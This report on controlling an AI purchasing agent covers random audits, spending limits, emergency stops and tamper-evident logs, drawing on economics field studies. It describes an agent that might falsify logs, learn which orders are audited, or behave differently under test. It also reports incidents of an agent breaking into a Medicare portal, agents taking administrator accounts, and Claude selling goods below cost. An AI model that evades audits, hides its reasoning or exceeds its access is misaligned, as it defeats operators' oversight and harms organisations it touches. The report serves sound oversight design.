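Economists arrived at random audits differently, by studying contracts. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered a contract in which only one side knows the result and must pay for an audit to prove it to the other. For example, a company borrows money for a project, and only its managers know how much the project earned.

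Townsend first looked for the best fixed rule, under which a given report always leads to an audit or never does. Under that rule, the company pays a constant amount without an audit when the project goes well. When it goes badly, the company asks for an audit and pays less. This resembles an ordinary loan, with the audit in place of bankruptcy. The company has no reason to lie, because the only way to avoid the audit is to pay in full.

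In the same paper, Townsend showed that random checks can do better than his fixed rule. To illustrate his reasoning with invented numbers, suppose a project earns either $100 or $200, and the company owes $40 in the first case and $80 in the second. A company that earned $200 keeps $120 if it tells the truth. If it claims to have earned $100, it keeps $160 if it isn't audited and, under a harsh contract, nothing if it is. At an audit probability *a*, lying is worth (1 − *a*) × $160 on average, which is no better than $120 once *a* reaches 25%. Auditing one in four low reports is therefore enough, and it saves three-quarters of the cost of auditing them all. He conceded that this result weakens the case for his fixed rule.

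A decade later, Mookherjee and Png (1989) showed in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* that the advantage of random checks extends beyond a single example. If a tax authority can observe incomes only at a cost, it is best "in very general circumstances" to audit some reports at random and to reward taxpayers whose reports turn out to be true. The same analysis applies to insurers.

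Random audits can target some people or claims more than others. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, study somebody who divides a good among several claimants and can audit only some of them. The best method includes random audits aimed at particular claims. In *Optimal auditing and insurance in a dynamic model of tax compliance*, the tax authority leaves a taxpayer alone at first and starts random audits only after the taxpayer has reported a low income for a long time. A similar grace period would be a poor fit for the wholesaler, because its system is most likely to go wrong just after a change.

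In Townsend's contract, a company can avoid an audit only by paying its debt in full, and his fixed rule depends on that expense. The wholesaler's purchasing system can report "nothing unusual" about every order without penalty, so a rule that audits only the orders it reports as unusual gives it no reason to report honestly.

### Can an audit deter an AI system?

The buyer in these examples fears losing $1,900. An AI system has no wages to lose, and the wholesaler would have to pay any fine it imposed on the system. The threshold *g* / (*g* + *L*) applies to the system only if *L* stands for some other consequence that affects how the system chooses its actions.

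The expected correction might give the system a reason to comply. A system that plans ahead to keep the shelves full could foresee that an auditor who finds a forbidden order will have purchasing paused for a day, which would leave many shelves empty. But the same foresight gives it a reason to falsify the log or to find out which orders the auditor will see, so relying on this kind of obedience is risky.

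Using the threat of a stop to keep a system honest also conflicts with designs that make it accept being stopped. Under utility indifference, a stopped system receives exactly the score it would have expected without the stop, so it loses nothing. With *L* at zero, the threshold becomes *g* / *g*, or 100%, and no lower audit rate will deter the system.

Audits can also encourage compliance through training. If a developer deducts points for every violation that an auditor finds while the system learns by trial and error, a violation earns (1 − *a*) × *g* − *a* × *L* points on average, the same sum as in the buyer's case. The system could learn to comply without foreseeing the consequences of a violation. If the audit rate is below the threshold, however, training would reward violations on average. And if anything distinguished the audited cases from the rest, the system could learn to comply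 only in those, which is another reason to choose them at random. The wholesaler's system probably doesn't learn from individual orders. When an audit leads the buyer to correct the system's instructions or policies, later orders may improve, but the correction would work just as well on a system that had no information about audits.

The case for deterrence is stronger when the penalty falls on people who can change the system. Suppose the developer owes the wholesaler $1,900 for every bad order that an auditor finds. At ten bad orders a day and an audit rate of 3%, the developer owes $570 a day on average, so a $50,000 repair pays for itself in about three months. A supplier who overcharges, or who hides misleading text in a product description, can also lose money or a contract, and the same threshold applies to suppliers as to the buyer.

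The wholesaler can test whether the prospect of an audit changes the system's behavior. On days chosen at random, it adds a notice to the system's instructions saying that an auditor may check any order and that violations will lead to restrictions. It then compares the violation rates with and without the notice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 2% to 1%, it needs about 2,300 audits with the notice and as many without. At 30 audits a day, that takes about five months. Simulated orders would be quicker, but the system might treat them differently from real ones.

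Unless such a test shows an effect, the wholesaler should assume that auditing the system only detects violations. The number of orders to check then depends on how many bad orders the wholesaler can tolerate before finding one, not on the 5% threshold.

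## Do random audits work in practice?

The best evidence on audits comes from field experiments with village officials, mayors and factories. Audits changed behaviour in several of these studies, but much less where auditors couldn't prove what they suspected or where nobody expected a penalty. There seems to be no comparable experiment on AI agents.

### Village roads in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages on Java that were about to surface dirt roads with sand, rock and gravel in 2003, typically with grants of about $8,800. In some villages, chosen at random, officials learned before building began that government auditors would definitely inspect the project. In the other villages, the chance of an audit stayed at about 4%.

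Olken measured theft by comparing what each village claimed to have spent on its road with a cost estimate that didn't rely on the auditors or the village's accounts. After construction, engineers dug ten small holes in each road to see how much material it contained, while other researchers asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. His team also built four short test roads to find out how much sand and rock disappears without any theft.

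In villages that weren't promised an audit, 27.7% of the spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that were. Olken puts the effect at about eight percentage points, or roughly $700 per village, though one of his estimates was only 4.8 points, which could be due to chance. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, and villages already audited once during construction did no better than those still waiting for their first audit. The threat of an audit therefore seems to have mattered more than anything the auditors corrected.

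Almost a fifth of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain. The auditors reported a problem in 90% of the villages, but mostly in the paperwork, such as missing receipts or a purchase without proper tenders. Prosecutions were rare, so officials mainly risked embarrassment at a village meeting or defeat at the next election. The chance that a theft leads to a penalty is

audit rate × chance of proof × chance of a penalty once there is proof

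Suppose an audit is certain, but auditors can prove only one theft in five, and a quarter of proven thefts are penalized. An official is then penalized for only 5% of thefts. Missing spending fell to an estimated 6% in villages that were promised an audit and whose heads faced re-election within two years.

Some officials may also have switched to favours that the auditors didn't check. The promise of an audit made relatives of the project's head 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. Olken thinks favouritism is the more likely explanation, but he can't rule out that officials hired relatives because the relatives worked harder.

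### Brazil's audit lottery

Olken tested an announced audit that was certain to happen. In 2003, Brazil's federal audit agency, the CGU, began choosing municipalities to audit by public lottery, usually 60 at a time. It sent 10 to 15 auditors to each for a week or two, with instructions from headquarters on which projects to inspect. It then published their report and sent it to prosecutors, the police and the local council. By February 2015 the CGU had done 2,241 of these audits.

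Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time. The lottery had determined which municipalities were in each group. Auditors found 7.9% fewer corrupt acts in the previously audited municipalities. Because both groups faced the same risk of a new audit, this figure excludes any corruption that the risk itself had already deterred.

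An audit also made later legal action, such as a police operation or a mayor's conviction, 20% more likely. In the economic model that Avis and colleagues fitted to the data, the threat of legal penalties explains 72% of the fall in corruption. Each audit of a neighbouring municipality also reduced corruption by 7.5% in places with a local AM radio station, but had no detectable effect in places without local media. Audits had no detectable effect on mismanagement, meaning irregularities that didn't amount to corruption.

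In a separate experiment, the CGU told 120 municipalities in May 2009 that it would audit 30 of them a year later, which raised their annual audit risk from about 5% to 25%. Zamboni and Litschig (2018), in *Audit risk and rent extraction*, found that the higher risk reduced the share of purchasing processes with evidence of corruption by about 15 percentage points, and the share of money involved by about 10. Most of the improvement came from purchases where officials could restrict competition and choose the supplier. The higher risk made no difference to open auctions, which had less corruption to begin with.

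The higher risk of an audit had no measurable effect on health services, where patients reported closed clinics and absent doctors. Zamboni and Litschig suggest two reasons. Health workers who neglected their jobs risked dismissal at worst, while corrupt purchasing officials risked fines and prison. Purchasing also leaves a document at every step, but when a patient says the clinic was closed and the staff deny it, an auditor can't tell who is right.

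The experiment was fairly small, since the CGU audited only 30 of the municipalities it had warned. Officials may also have moved their corruption to money that federal auditors don't check, or delayed it until the year was over.

### Paying auditors to tell the truth

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories have to hire an auditor to measure their emissions. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost around 40,000. Some auditors evidently made up their readings. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for dust and soot from boilers, but when independent engineers repeated the measurements, 59% of the readings were above it.

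Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
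4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant's emissions were legal. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so hiring better auditors doesn't fully explain the improvement. The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, improved most.

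Under the old system, a plant that disliked an honest auditor could hire a more lenient one, even though auditors needed certification, could serve the same plant for only three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. Duflo and colleagues introduced their changes as a package, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Even under the new system, suspiciously many readings were just below the limit.

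### What carries over to AI systems

The officials in these studies could lose their reputations, jobs or freedom. The Brazilian results therefore probably apply to the wholesaler's suppliers, its staff and the system's developer, but they aren't evidence that audits deter the AI system.

Many of an AI system's errors, such as misreading a stock figure or ordering the wrong size of envelope, resemble Brazil's mismanagement more than its corruption. The prospect of a penalty doesn't show anyone how to avoid an honest mistake. Audits will reduce such errors only if somebody finds and fixes the cause of each one.

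Removing the cause can be easier in software than among mayors, who may never hear about an audit in the next town. If the wholesaler runs the same system in 12 branches, a corrected policy can reach all of them the same day. If the branches use the same model, instructions and policies, they are also likely to share faults, so an audit of one provides evidence about the others.

Something similar to the shift towards hiring relatives could also happen at the wholesaler. If auditors check every sampled order for price and supplier, and the wholesaler keeps adjusting the system until these are right, the remaining errors will be in things that nobody checks, such as quality or delivery terms. To look for these, the wholesaler could have its auditor examine three of the 30 daily orders without a checklist and ask whether a sensible buyer would have placed them.

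### Records the system can't rewrite

Olken's engineers dug holes because the people under suspicion had written the accounts. The same problem arises when an agent writes its own log. The enforcement point should therefore write the log and store it where the agent can't access it. Each entry needs the proposed order, the data the system used, the versions of the model and the policy, and the decision.

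Programmers can also make tampering visible. The software numbers the entries and gives each a digital fingerprint, calculated from its text and the previous entry's fingerprint. If somebody alters entry 400, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. The wholesaler can send the day's last fingerprint to its outside accountants, who can then detect any later change to that day's entries, even one made by an administrator.

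This protects an entry after the software has written it, but doesn't prove that the entry was true or that every order has one, since some orders may bypass the enforcement point. The auditor should therefore work in both directions, checking whether the goods in the log arrived and what they cost, and checking that the payments on the bank statement and the warehouse's deliveries have matching entries in the log. If suppliers send 1,003 invoices for a day with 1,000 logged orders, at least three orders need an explanation.

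Complete records can still be lost. An agent that creates administrator accounts for itself, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face incident, might be able to delete logs. Keeping a copy with a separate company, under a different password, reduces this risk. The wholesaler also has to keep its records long enough. If the software deletes them after 30 days and a supplier sends its invoice after 45, the auditor has nothing to compare the invoice with.

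### An explanation is a claim

If the auditor asks the system why it ordered 400 boxes of toner, the answer will probably sound sensible but may not describe what led to the order. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a model had used the hint. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models may describe their reasoning more accurately, but an auditor can't tell whether one has done so for a particular order.

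An explanation still gives the auditor something to check. If the stated reason for an order is that Supplier B was cheapest, the auditor can look up that day's prices. Checking the prices before reading the explanation is better, because a plausible explanation makes a bad order easier to accept.

A system may explain a decision with a true statement that wasn't its real reason. For example, Supplier B may have been the cheapest, but the system may have chosen it because it came first in the list. The auditor can test this by running the same decision ten times with the list in its original order and ten times with it reversed. If the choice follows the position in the list, price wasn't the reason.

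### An auditor who can find out and is free to report

The Brazilian auditors had little chance of proving that a clinic had been closed, because no reliable record existed. The wholesaler's auditor would have the same problem if the agent's log were the only evidence available, so the auditor should be able to enter the warehouse or call a supplier without asking the purchasing manager first.

The auditor also needs to know the trade. In Indonesia the auditors found paperwork problems where Olken's engineers found missing rock. The paperwork was still informative, because villages that the auditors scored one standard deviation higher on administration had about 5.5 percentage points less money missing. If the wholesaler's auditor finds an order with no delivery note, it is worth checking whether the goods exist.

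The Gujarat results suggest that certificates and rules of conduct can't make up for a bad financial arrangement. The audit is partly a check on the purchasing manager's policies, so the manager shouldn't choose the auditor or control the budget. The finance department could assign auditors from a pool at a flat fee and have somebody else repeat six of each day's 30 audits, which takes an hour.

The wholesaler would learn less from repeating audits than the researchers in Gujarat did. There, 44% of the repeated readings under the old system were above the legal limit, so a lenient auditor soon stood out. If 1% of the wholesaler's orders are bad, 180 repeated audits in a month will include about two bad orders, far too few to judge any auditor. The wholesaler would have to plant bad orders as well. Any bonus should depend on accuracy, because paying for every bad order reported would encourage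 auditors to report good ones as bad.

An AI model could audit all 1,000 orders cheaply. If the same model placed the orders, it may repeat its mistakes when it audits them, and its developer may have an interest in a good result. A person should still audit a random sample, including orders that the AI auditor passed, to find out how much it misses.

### Real work as well as staged tests

AI models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently than they do in ordinary work. An operator that relies only on staged tests may therefore get a misleadingly good result, so it should also audit real work after the fact. Because the software draws the wholesaler's sample only after midnight, the system can't identify in advance which orders an auditor will see.

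Inspectors who check on people take similar precautions. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters that day and switch them off afterwards, but the engineers who repeated the readings came unannounced. In Indonesia, the villages knew about the government's audit but did not hear about the survey of their roads until the engineers arrived.

Staged tests are still necessary for actions that are too dangerous to discover only after they happen, such as sending confidential prices to a competitor.

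### Somebody has to act

Zamboni and Litschig describe a scheme in India in which a charity recorded whether nurses turned up at randomly selected health centres. Absence fell at first, but after 18 months the scheme had stopped working because its administrators had undermined it. In Gujarat, the regulator trusted the old audit reports so little that its review of them was mostly a formality.

The wholesaler should decide beforehand who has to respond to each kind of finding, and how quickly. For example, if an auditor discovers an order from a banned country, the system might stop buying that type of product until the purchasing manager has found the cause. If the manager does nothing, the auditor should be able to go to the company's owners.

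Delay can also make a finding much less useful. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending in an internal test broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses messages released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the break-in |
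|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent got into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff found the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office heard about it | 92 |

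OpenAI discovered the break-in by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The records existed, but nearly eight weeks passed before anyone documented what they contained. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*, the company said it spent the next four weeks "validating and investigating the facts". Checking the facts takes time, but a company can issue an early warning and say that its findings are provisional.

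The damage seems to have been limited. The agent read parts of internal program files and created a small test file, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. But it got in without an account or a password. Services Australia went 12 weeks without a warning that could have prompted it to repair the weakness, and somebody with worse intentions might have used the same route in that time. The agency's own monitoring also missed the intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

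A random audit would almost certainly have missed it as well. Even a sample of a million runs out of a billion has a one in 1,000 chance of including any particular run. Finding rare and serious actions requires software that searches every record for warning signs, such as an attempt to get into somebody else's server. Random audits can then reveal the kinds of violations the search misses, if those are common enough to appear in a sample.

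With the same delays, a fault that produced ten bad orders a day at $200 each would cost the wholesaler $108,000 in the 54 days before anyone discovered it, and another $58,000 in the 29 days before anyone acted. The wholesaler could require its auditor to finish each day's sample within a week of delivery, and require somebody to respond to a serious finding within a day.

### What companies do now

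In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator might see incidents in internal tests, like the one that led to the Medicare break-in, long before the developer announces them.

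The experience in Gujarat is a reason to ask who chooses and pays these evaluators. If the developer can replace an evaluator who reports bad news, that evaluator is in much the same position as the old factory auditors. It also matters whether evaluators can draw their own samples from the full records, and whether they can warn an affected organisation without the developer's permission.

Evaluators embedded at a developer wouldn't check the wholesaler's purchases. No developer or large operator appears to have published a scheme in which independent auditors fully check a random sample of its deployed agents' actions and report how many broke policy. OpenAI and Anthropic have described monitoring that relies largely on AI models to look for suspicious activity, and the number of alerts doesn't show how much those models miss.

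The wholesaler therefore can't look up a normal violation rate for a purchasing agent and has to measure its own. Before buying an agent, it can ask the vendor how many real actions people have audited, how they chose those actions, how many violations they found, and what share of planted violations they caught.

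## Why are all four controls needed?

Each of the four controls works well against some faults and does nothing about others. Random audits, for example, measure how often the system breaks policy, but that doesn't help the wholesaler when the system suddenly orders at full speed or when the policy itself is wrong.

### Four faults at the wholesaler

Suppose the system starts placing $2,000 orders at 20 a minute, and somebody takes half an hour to stop it. Without a daily limit, it could spend $1.2 million in that time. The limit holds the day's total to $250,000, but the wholesaler still has to stop the system because the limit resets at midnight and the orders would begin again. The emergency stop matters more if the orders are the usual size of $200. Half an hour of those orders would total $120,000, which is within the limit, so only a quicker stop would reduce the loss. Stopping after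 five minutes would save $100,000.

Now suppose the system pays $50 too much on one order in a hundred. This adds $500 a day to spending of $200,000, so the limit blocks nothing, and nobody has a reason to use the emergency stop. The auditor has a 95% chance of finding an overpriced order within ten days, by which time the wholesaler has lost about $5,000. An auditor who recognises only 40% of the overpriced orders would need 25 days for the same chance, and the loss would be $12,500.

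Small losses like these have happened in practice. In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. As Gardhouse and colleagues recount, Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and by the end of the month the machine had lost money. In a later trial at the Wall Street Journal, it lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. A spending limit wouldn't have prevented the discounts, because it counts money spent, not money a seller fails to collect.

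The system may also follow a bad rule perfectly. Suppose the policy is to buy toner from the cheapest approved supplier, but that supplier's toner leaks and customers return one box in five. Every order follows the policy, so an auditor who checks orders against it passes them all. Stopping the system ends the purchases only until somebody restarts it. Somebody at the returns desk has to report the leaks, and somebody with authority over the policies has to exclude the supplier.

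A single email sending confidential prices to a competitor would do more harm than any of this. A spending limit would not stop it because sending an email costs nothing, nobody could reach the emergency stop in time, and an audit at the usual 3% rate would probably miss it. The wholesaler needs a rule or a limit on actions that blocks the email before it is sent, such as a rule that no file from the pricing folder may leave the company.

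| Fault | Emergency stop | Hard spending limit | Authority over policies | Random audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders at top speed | Ends the fault, after a delay | Holds the day's total to $250,000 | Lets the buyer lower the permitted pace afterwards | Too late |
| One order in 100 overpriced by $50 | Nobody knows to use it | Never reached | Lets the buyer add a price check once somebody finds the fault | Finds it within ten days, with 95% probability |
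| A rule that favours leaking toner | Interrupts the purchases | Caps the purchases | Corrects the rule | Passes every order |
| One email with confidential prices | Too late | No effect | Blocks the email, if somebody foresaw it | Misses it, with 97% probability |

Policy control helps in every row, but it is not enough on its own. The buyer can correct the pace, the prices and the toner rule only after somebody discovers what is wrong, and the rule about the pricing folder helps only if it exists before the email.

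### Taking one control away

Without an emergency stop, the wholesaler could block purchases by cutting the spending limit to zero, but the system could still send emails, change stock records and cancel contracts. A new policy that forbids everything would come closer to an emergency stop, but it would cover only actions that pass through the enforcement point.

Without a spending limit, losses can keep growing until someone stops the system. If it runs at its top speed of $40,000 a minute from midnight until the staff arrive at eight, it commits $19.2 million. With the limit, it can commit at most $250,000 in those hours.

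A wholesaler without authority over the policies can discover faults but not fix them. If the software vendor controls the purchasing rules, the wholesaler has to ask the vendor to exclude the leaking toner. Until the vendor does so, the wholesaler must either keep using a faulty purchasing system or go without one.

Without audits, the overpricing could continue for a year and cost $182,500. The wholesaler's 30 daily audits cost about $55,000 a year at $5 each, so catching this one small fault would justify them if it would otherwise have lasted more than about four months. Without audits, the wholesaler would also lose its best evidence that the other controls work. An order that bypasses the enforcement point isn't checked against the policies or the spending limit, and the wholesaler may discover it only when the auditor compares the log with the bank statement.

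### A budget, requests for more, and audits

Economists arrived at a similar combination by studying how companies hand out money. *The Capital Budgeting Process* (Harris and Raviv, 1996) explains companies' budgeting procedures as a response to division managers having interests of their own and information that headquarters lacks. *Optimal Dynamic Capital Budgeting* (Malenko, 2018) summarises Harris and Raviv's solution for a single project. Headquarters gives the manager an initial amount to spend, and the manager can ask for more under the threat of an audit.

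Suppose a manager values the prestige of a large division at 10 cents for every dollar it spends. She may spend $200,000 without questions, which is worth $20,000 to her. If she falsely claims to need $300,000, she gets $30,000 worth of prestige if the request isn't audited, and nothing if headquarters audits it and discovers the lie. As in Townsend's contract, random audits are enough. If headquarters audits one request in three, a false claim is worth $20,000 to her on average, so she gains nothing by lying.

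With only a limit, a division with an excellent large project couldn't pay for it. With only audits, headquarters would have to examine many small purchases. The right balance depends on what an audit costs. According to Malenko (2010), in *Optimal Design of Internal Capital Markets*, a fixed budget alone is best if audits are prohibitively expensive, and headquarters should check everything if they are free. He mentions a textile plant in India whose manager needs a supervisor's approval for even very minor spending. The supervisor lives next door, so checking probably takes him little effort.

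Malenko's later paper extends the scheme to a long series of projects. The manager gets a spending account that headquarters refills over time, and pays for small projects from it without an audit. Headquarters audits projects above a certain size and pays for them separately, even if the account holds enough money. The manager has a reason to limit spending because money spent today isn't available tomorrow. In the basic version, headquarters audits every project above the threshold, and random audits appear only in an extension.

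The wholesaler could also use a separate payment. A $2,500 order that the buyer has checked and authorised could come out of a second budget, so that a few large orders don't use up the money for the day's small ones. The second budget would need a hard limit too.

Harris and Raviv found that even the best scheme can lead to too little investment when capital is very productive and too much when it isn't. A fixed daily limit at the wholesaler would have the same defect, blocking good orders before the school year starts and allowing wasteful ones in a quiet month.

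Real companies combine these tools. *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms* (Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes, 2024) reports a 2010 survey of 115 finance chiefs at European companies. Nearly all the companies required central approval for major investments, but on average about 40% of capital spending needed no explicit approval from headquarters. Only 11.6% of the finance chiefs contacted completed the survey, so the figures may not be typical.

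### Where an AI system breaks the assumptions

The economic argument assumes that the manager knows more than headquarters, gains from spending and loses something when an audit exposes a false report. It also assumes that audits cost money and reveal the truth, and that headquarters keeps to the audit plan it announced. The first two assumptions fit many human firms. In the survey by Hoang and colleagues, 71% of finance chiefs agreed that division managers know their business better than headquarters does, and 56% agreed that managers prefer to run large divisions with more capital.

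The economists' model fits an AI system less well than it fits a manager. The wholesaler's harness can record everything the system read before it placed an order, which no company can do with a manager, so the gap between what the system knows and what the wholesaler knows may be smaller. The system also gets no prestige from a large budget. If it is instructed to keep the shelves full, with no mention of cost, it may still overspend as readily as an ambitious manager, but nobody can say by how much. The wholesaler therefore can't calculate the best limit and audit rate the way the economists do.

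The threat of punishment is a larger problem. In Malenko's scheme, a manager caught lying never gets money or projects again, but nobody has shown that any such consequence deters a purchasing agent. The spending account has a related weakness, because it relies on the manager wanting to save money for later projects. An agent that starts each session with no record of the last one has no reason to save and could spend the whole account on its first job.

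In these models, the manager also knows exactly how good her project is, so any false report is deliberate. A purchasing system can request more money without misreporting anything and still be wrong about the order, and no deterrent prevents that kind of mistake. A person should therefore check the largest requests before the money goes out.

A follow-up paper, *Capital Budgeting and Delegation* (Harris and Raviv, 1998), adds another condition. Delegating decisions saves the cost of investigating every proposal, and it works because the lower manager's preferences are similar, though not identical, to the superior's. An operator can't assume that similarity with an AI system, whose mistakes may look nothing like a human buyer's.

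The arrangement in the economic models can be applied to AI systems, but the proof that it is the best one doesn't carry over. A hard spending limit blocks an order whether or not the system cares about the consequences, and a person sees the unusual orders because the system must ask to exceed the limit. The models support combining a limit with audits, but they provide no argument for an emergency stop. In these models, headquarters also knows enough at the start to design rules it never has to rewrite.

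### Why the failure rates don't simply multiply

Multiplying the failure rates of the four controls shows how often all four would fail at once only if the failures are independent. For example, if the emergency stop fails one time in ten and the spending limit independently fails one time in twenty, both fail one time in 200, or 0.5%.

Now add a shared cause that disables both controls in 2% of cases. In the other 98%, they fail independently as before, so the chance that both fail is

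0.02 + 0.98 × 0.005 = 0.0249

Both controls therefore fail together about 2.5% of the time, or one time in 40. Monthly drills that make the stop ten times as reliable only lower this to about 2%, while halving the probability of the shared cause lowers it to 1.5%. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the shared cause is more likely than separate failures happening at the same time.

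Multiplying all four failure rates would be wrong even if the failures had no shared cause, because most faults can be stopped by only one or two of the controls. For example, the chance that the confidential prices get out is the chance that the rule fails to block the email, and a reliable spending limit doesn't reduce it.

| Shared cause | How it weakens several controls | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
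| One administrator account | Anyone who gets into it can disable the stop, raise the limit, rewrite the policies and delete the log | Separate accounts that the agent can't reach |
| One cloud provider | An outage can take down the enforcement point, the stop and the log while part of the agent runs on elsewhere | Block every order that the software can't check, and keep a way to halt payments through the bank |
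| One log | An order missing from it triggers no alarm, uses up no budget and never reaches the auditor | Compare the log with bank statements and deliveries |
| One overworked person | Alarms, requests, policy changes and audit findings all wait for the same person | Divide the work and name a deputy for each task |

OpenAI's agents gained administrator accounts in the Hugging Face incident, so the risk doesn't come only from outsiders.

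An overworked person is easy to overlook because diagrams of the software don't include him. Suppose one buyer at the wholesaler does everything. The 30 audits take five hours, five unusual orders take an hour and a quarter, and ten smaller queries take two minutes each. That is 6 hours and 35 minutes of work before he handles any alarms or policy changes. On a busy day he will probably skip some audits, because nobody complains when he does.

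Layers of protection can fail together if they depend on the same component. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) describes seven layers of technical protection for agents that manage computer systems through Kubernetes, a program that runs other software across many machines. He assumes that an attacker has taken full control of the agent. But all the layers depend on a few components that he has to trust, including Kubernetes's control software, the gateway that checks the agent's tool calls, the software that applies the policies and the service that verifies identities. An attacker who also gained control of the identity service could cause several layers to fail at once.

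His design avoids some of this dependence. One set of rules sits in Kubernetes itself, so it applies even if the agent steals a credential and bypasses the gateway. In his sample configuration, Kubernetes also refuses a request if it can't evaluate the rule. The wholesaler should want the same default, because if an enforcement point lets orders through when it crashes, the agent can spend without limit during the crash.

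The wholesaler can look for shared causes of failure by listing the accounts, computers, data and people each control needs. Anything on two lists could make both controls fail. A drill can then test the most serious of these, for instance by locking the administrator's account for an hour and checking whether the night supervisor can still stop the system.

### Is narrow access enough on its own?

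Some critics think the debate pays too much attention to the emergency stop. Daniel Popovski of the Governance Institute of Australia, in *AI kill switch no silver bullet*, calls it a last resort and argues that organisations should concentrate on preventing agents from misbehaving. He recommends the principle of least privilege, giving an agent only the access its work requires. He also wants boards to approve a statement of authority for each agent, covering the decisions it may make, the thresholds that apply and the matters reserved for people.

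He is right about rare and serious harm. A purchasing system that can't open the pricing folder can't send its contents to a competitor, even if the system is confused or manipulated, and this protection doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem in time. Narrow access also makes the other controls easier to run. If the system has accounts at 10 suppliers instead of 40, the emergency stop has to cover fewer logins and an auditor has fewer places to check.

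But a purchasing system has to be able to buy things, so it can overpay by $50 or order leaking toner using only the access its work requires. Access narrow enough to prevent both would leave it unable to do its job. Its needs also change, so somebody has to review the access list, which is part of the authority over policies. Besides narrow access, Popovski's safeguards include logging, continuous monitoring and a mandatory fail-safe for high-risk systems.

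The wholesaler should therefore restrict access first, then apply the four controls to whatever access remains. An agent that only summarises delivery reports, and can't send, buy or change anything, needs a cap on computing costs, a way to switch it off and an occasional check of its summaries. A shop that places 20 orders a day may not need a self-governing system, because a person can approve all the orders in 40 minutes.

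### Are four controls too few?

The opposite objection is that the four controls leave out two others that are also needed, rollback (undoing what the system has done) and live monitoring. Podala Narasimha includes both. He would route an agent's changes through a shared record wherever possible, so that people can review a change before it takes effect and reverse it afterwards. He would also link each request to the model calls, tool calls and approvals that followed, and have software cut the agent off when it acts too often. He reports no measurements, so we can't tell from his paper how much either addition would reduce the damage.

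The case for monitoring is strong, because an emergency stop is useless until somebody knows to use it. How the alarm is set matters more than whether monitoring counts as a fifth control or as part of the stop. With $2,000 orders, an alarm set at 100 orders in five minutes would let the system commit $200,000 before it went off, not much less than the daily limit allows. An alarm set at $10,000 in five minutes would go off after five such orders, or about 15 seconds at full speed. It would also go off on some busy mornings, which is acceptable if a needless pause does little harm and doesn't happen every day.

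Rollback fills a different gap, because the four controls can prevent, limit, end or reveal a fault but cannot cancel an order that a supplier has already accepted. If the runaway system places 125 orders of $2,000 before the limit blocks it, and the wholesaler can cancel 100 of them, its commitment falls from $250,000 to $50,000. Good cancellation terms with the main suppliers may therefore be as useful as a lower limit, without getting in the way of ordinary purchasing.

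Some actions can't be undone. Nobody can recall a price list that a competitor has read, and restoring a database doesn't help a customer who has already received the wrong medicine. An operator should decide which actions it can undo before it sets the policies, and give the system more freedom with those. It should also test whether it can undo them in practice, since a supplier that promises free cancellation may answer email only on weekdays.

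## Who should hold the controls, and what does the law require?

The wholesaler's purchasing system runs on another company's model, so that developer can also stop purchasing by switching the model off, even if the wholesaler objects. A government can force the developer to cut off access, as the United States did with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

### What each of them can reach

| | Operator | Developer | Government |
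|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Its own system, including orders still waiting at the enforcement point | The model, for one customer or for all of them | Nothing directly, but it can order a company to stop |
| Limit | What the system spends and how often it acts | How much each customer uses the model | What companies may sell, and to whom |
| Rewrite | Its own policies and instructions | The model itself and the terms of use | The law |
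| Inspect | Every order, invoice and delivery | The requests that reach its service, if it keeps them | Whatever the law lets it demand |

The wholesaler has the closest view, since it knows that 60 office chairs are sitting unsold in the warehouse, while the developer sees at most a tool call ordering 40 more. But the developer may notice the same fault at hundreds of customers in one morning, while each customer sees only its own.

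A developer can stop its model from proposing new orders, but orders already proposed may still go out. If the developer blocks the model at 10:05, the wholesaler's harness may still send the orders proposed at 10:04, and nobody at the developer will call the suppliers to cancel them.

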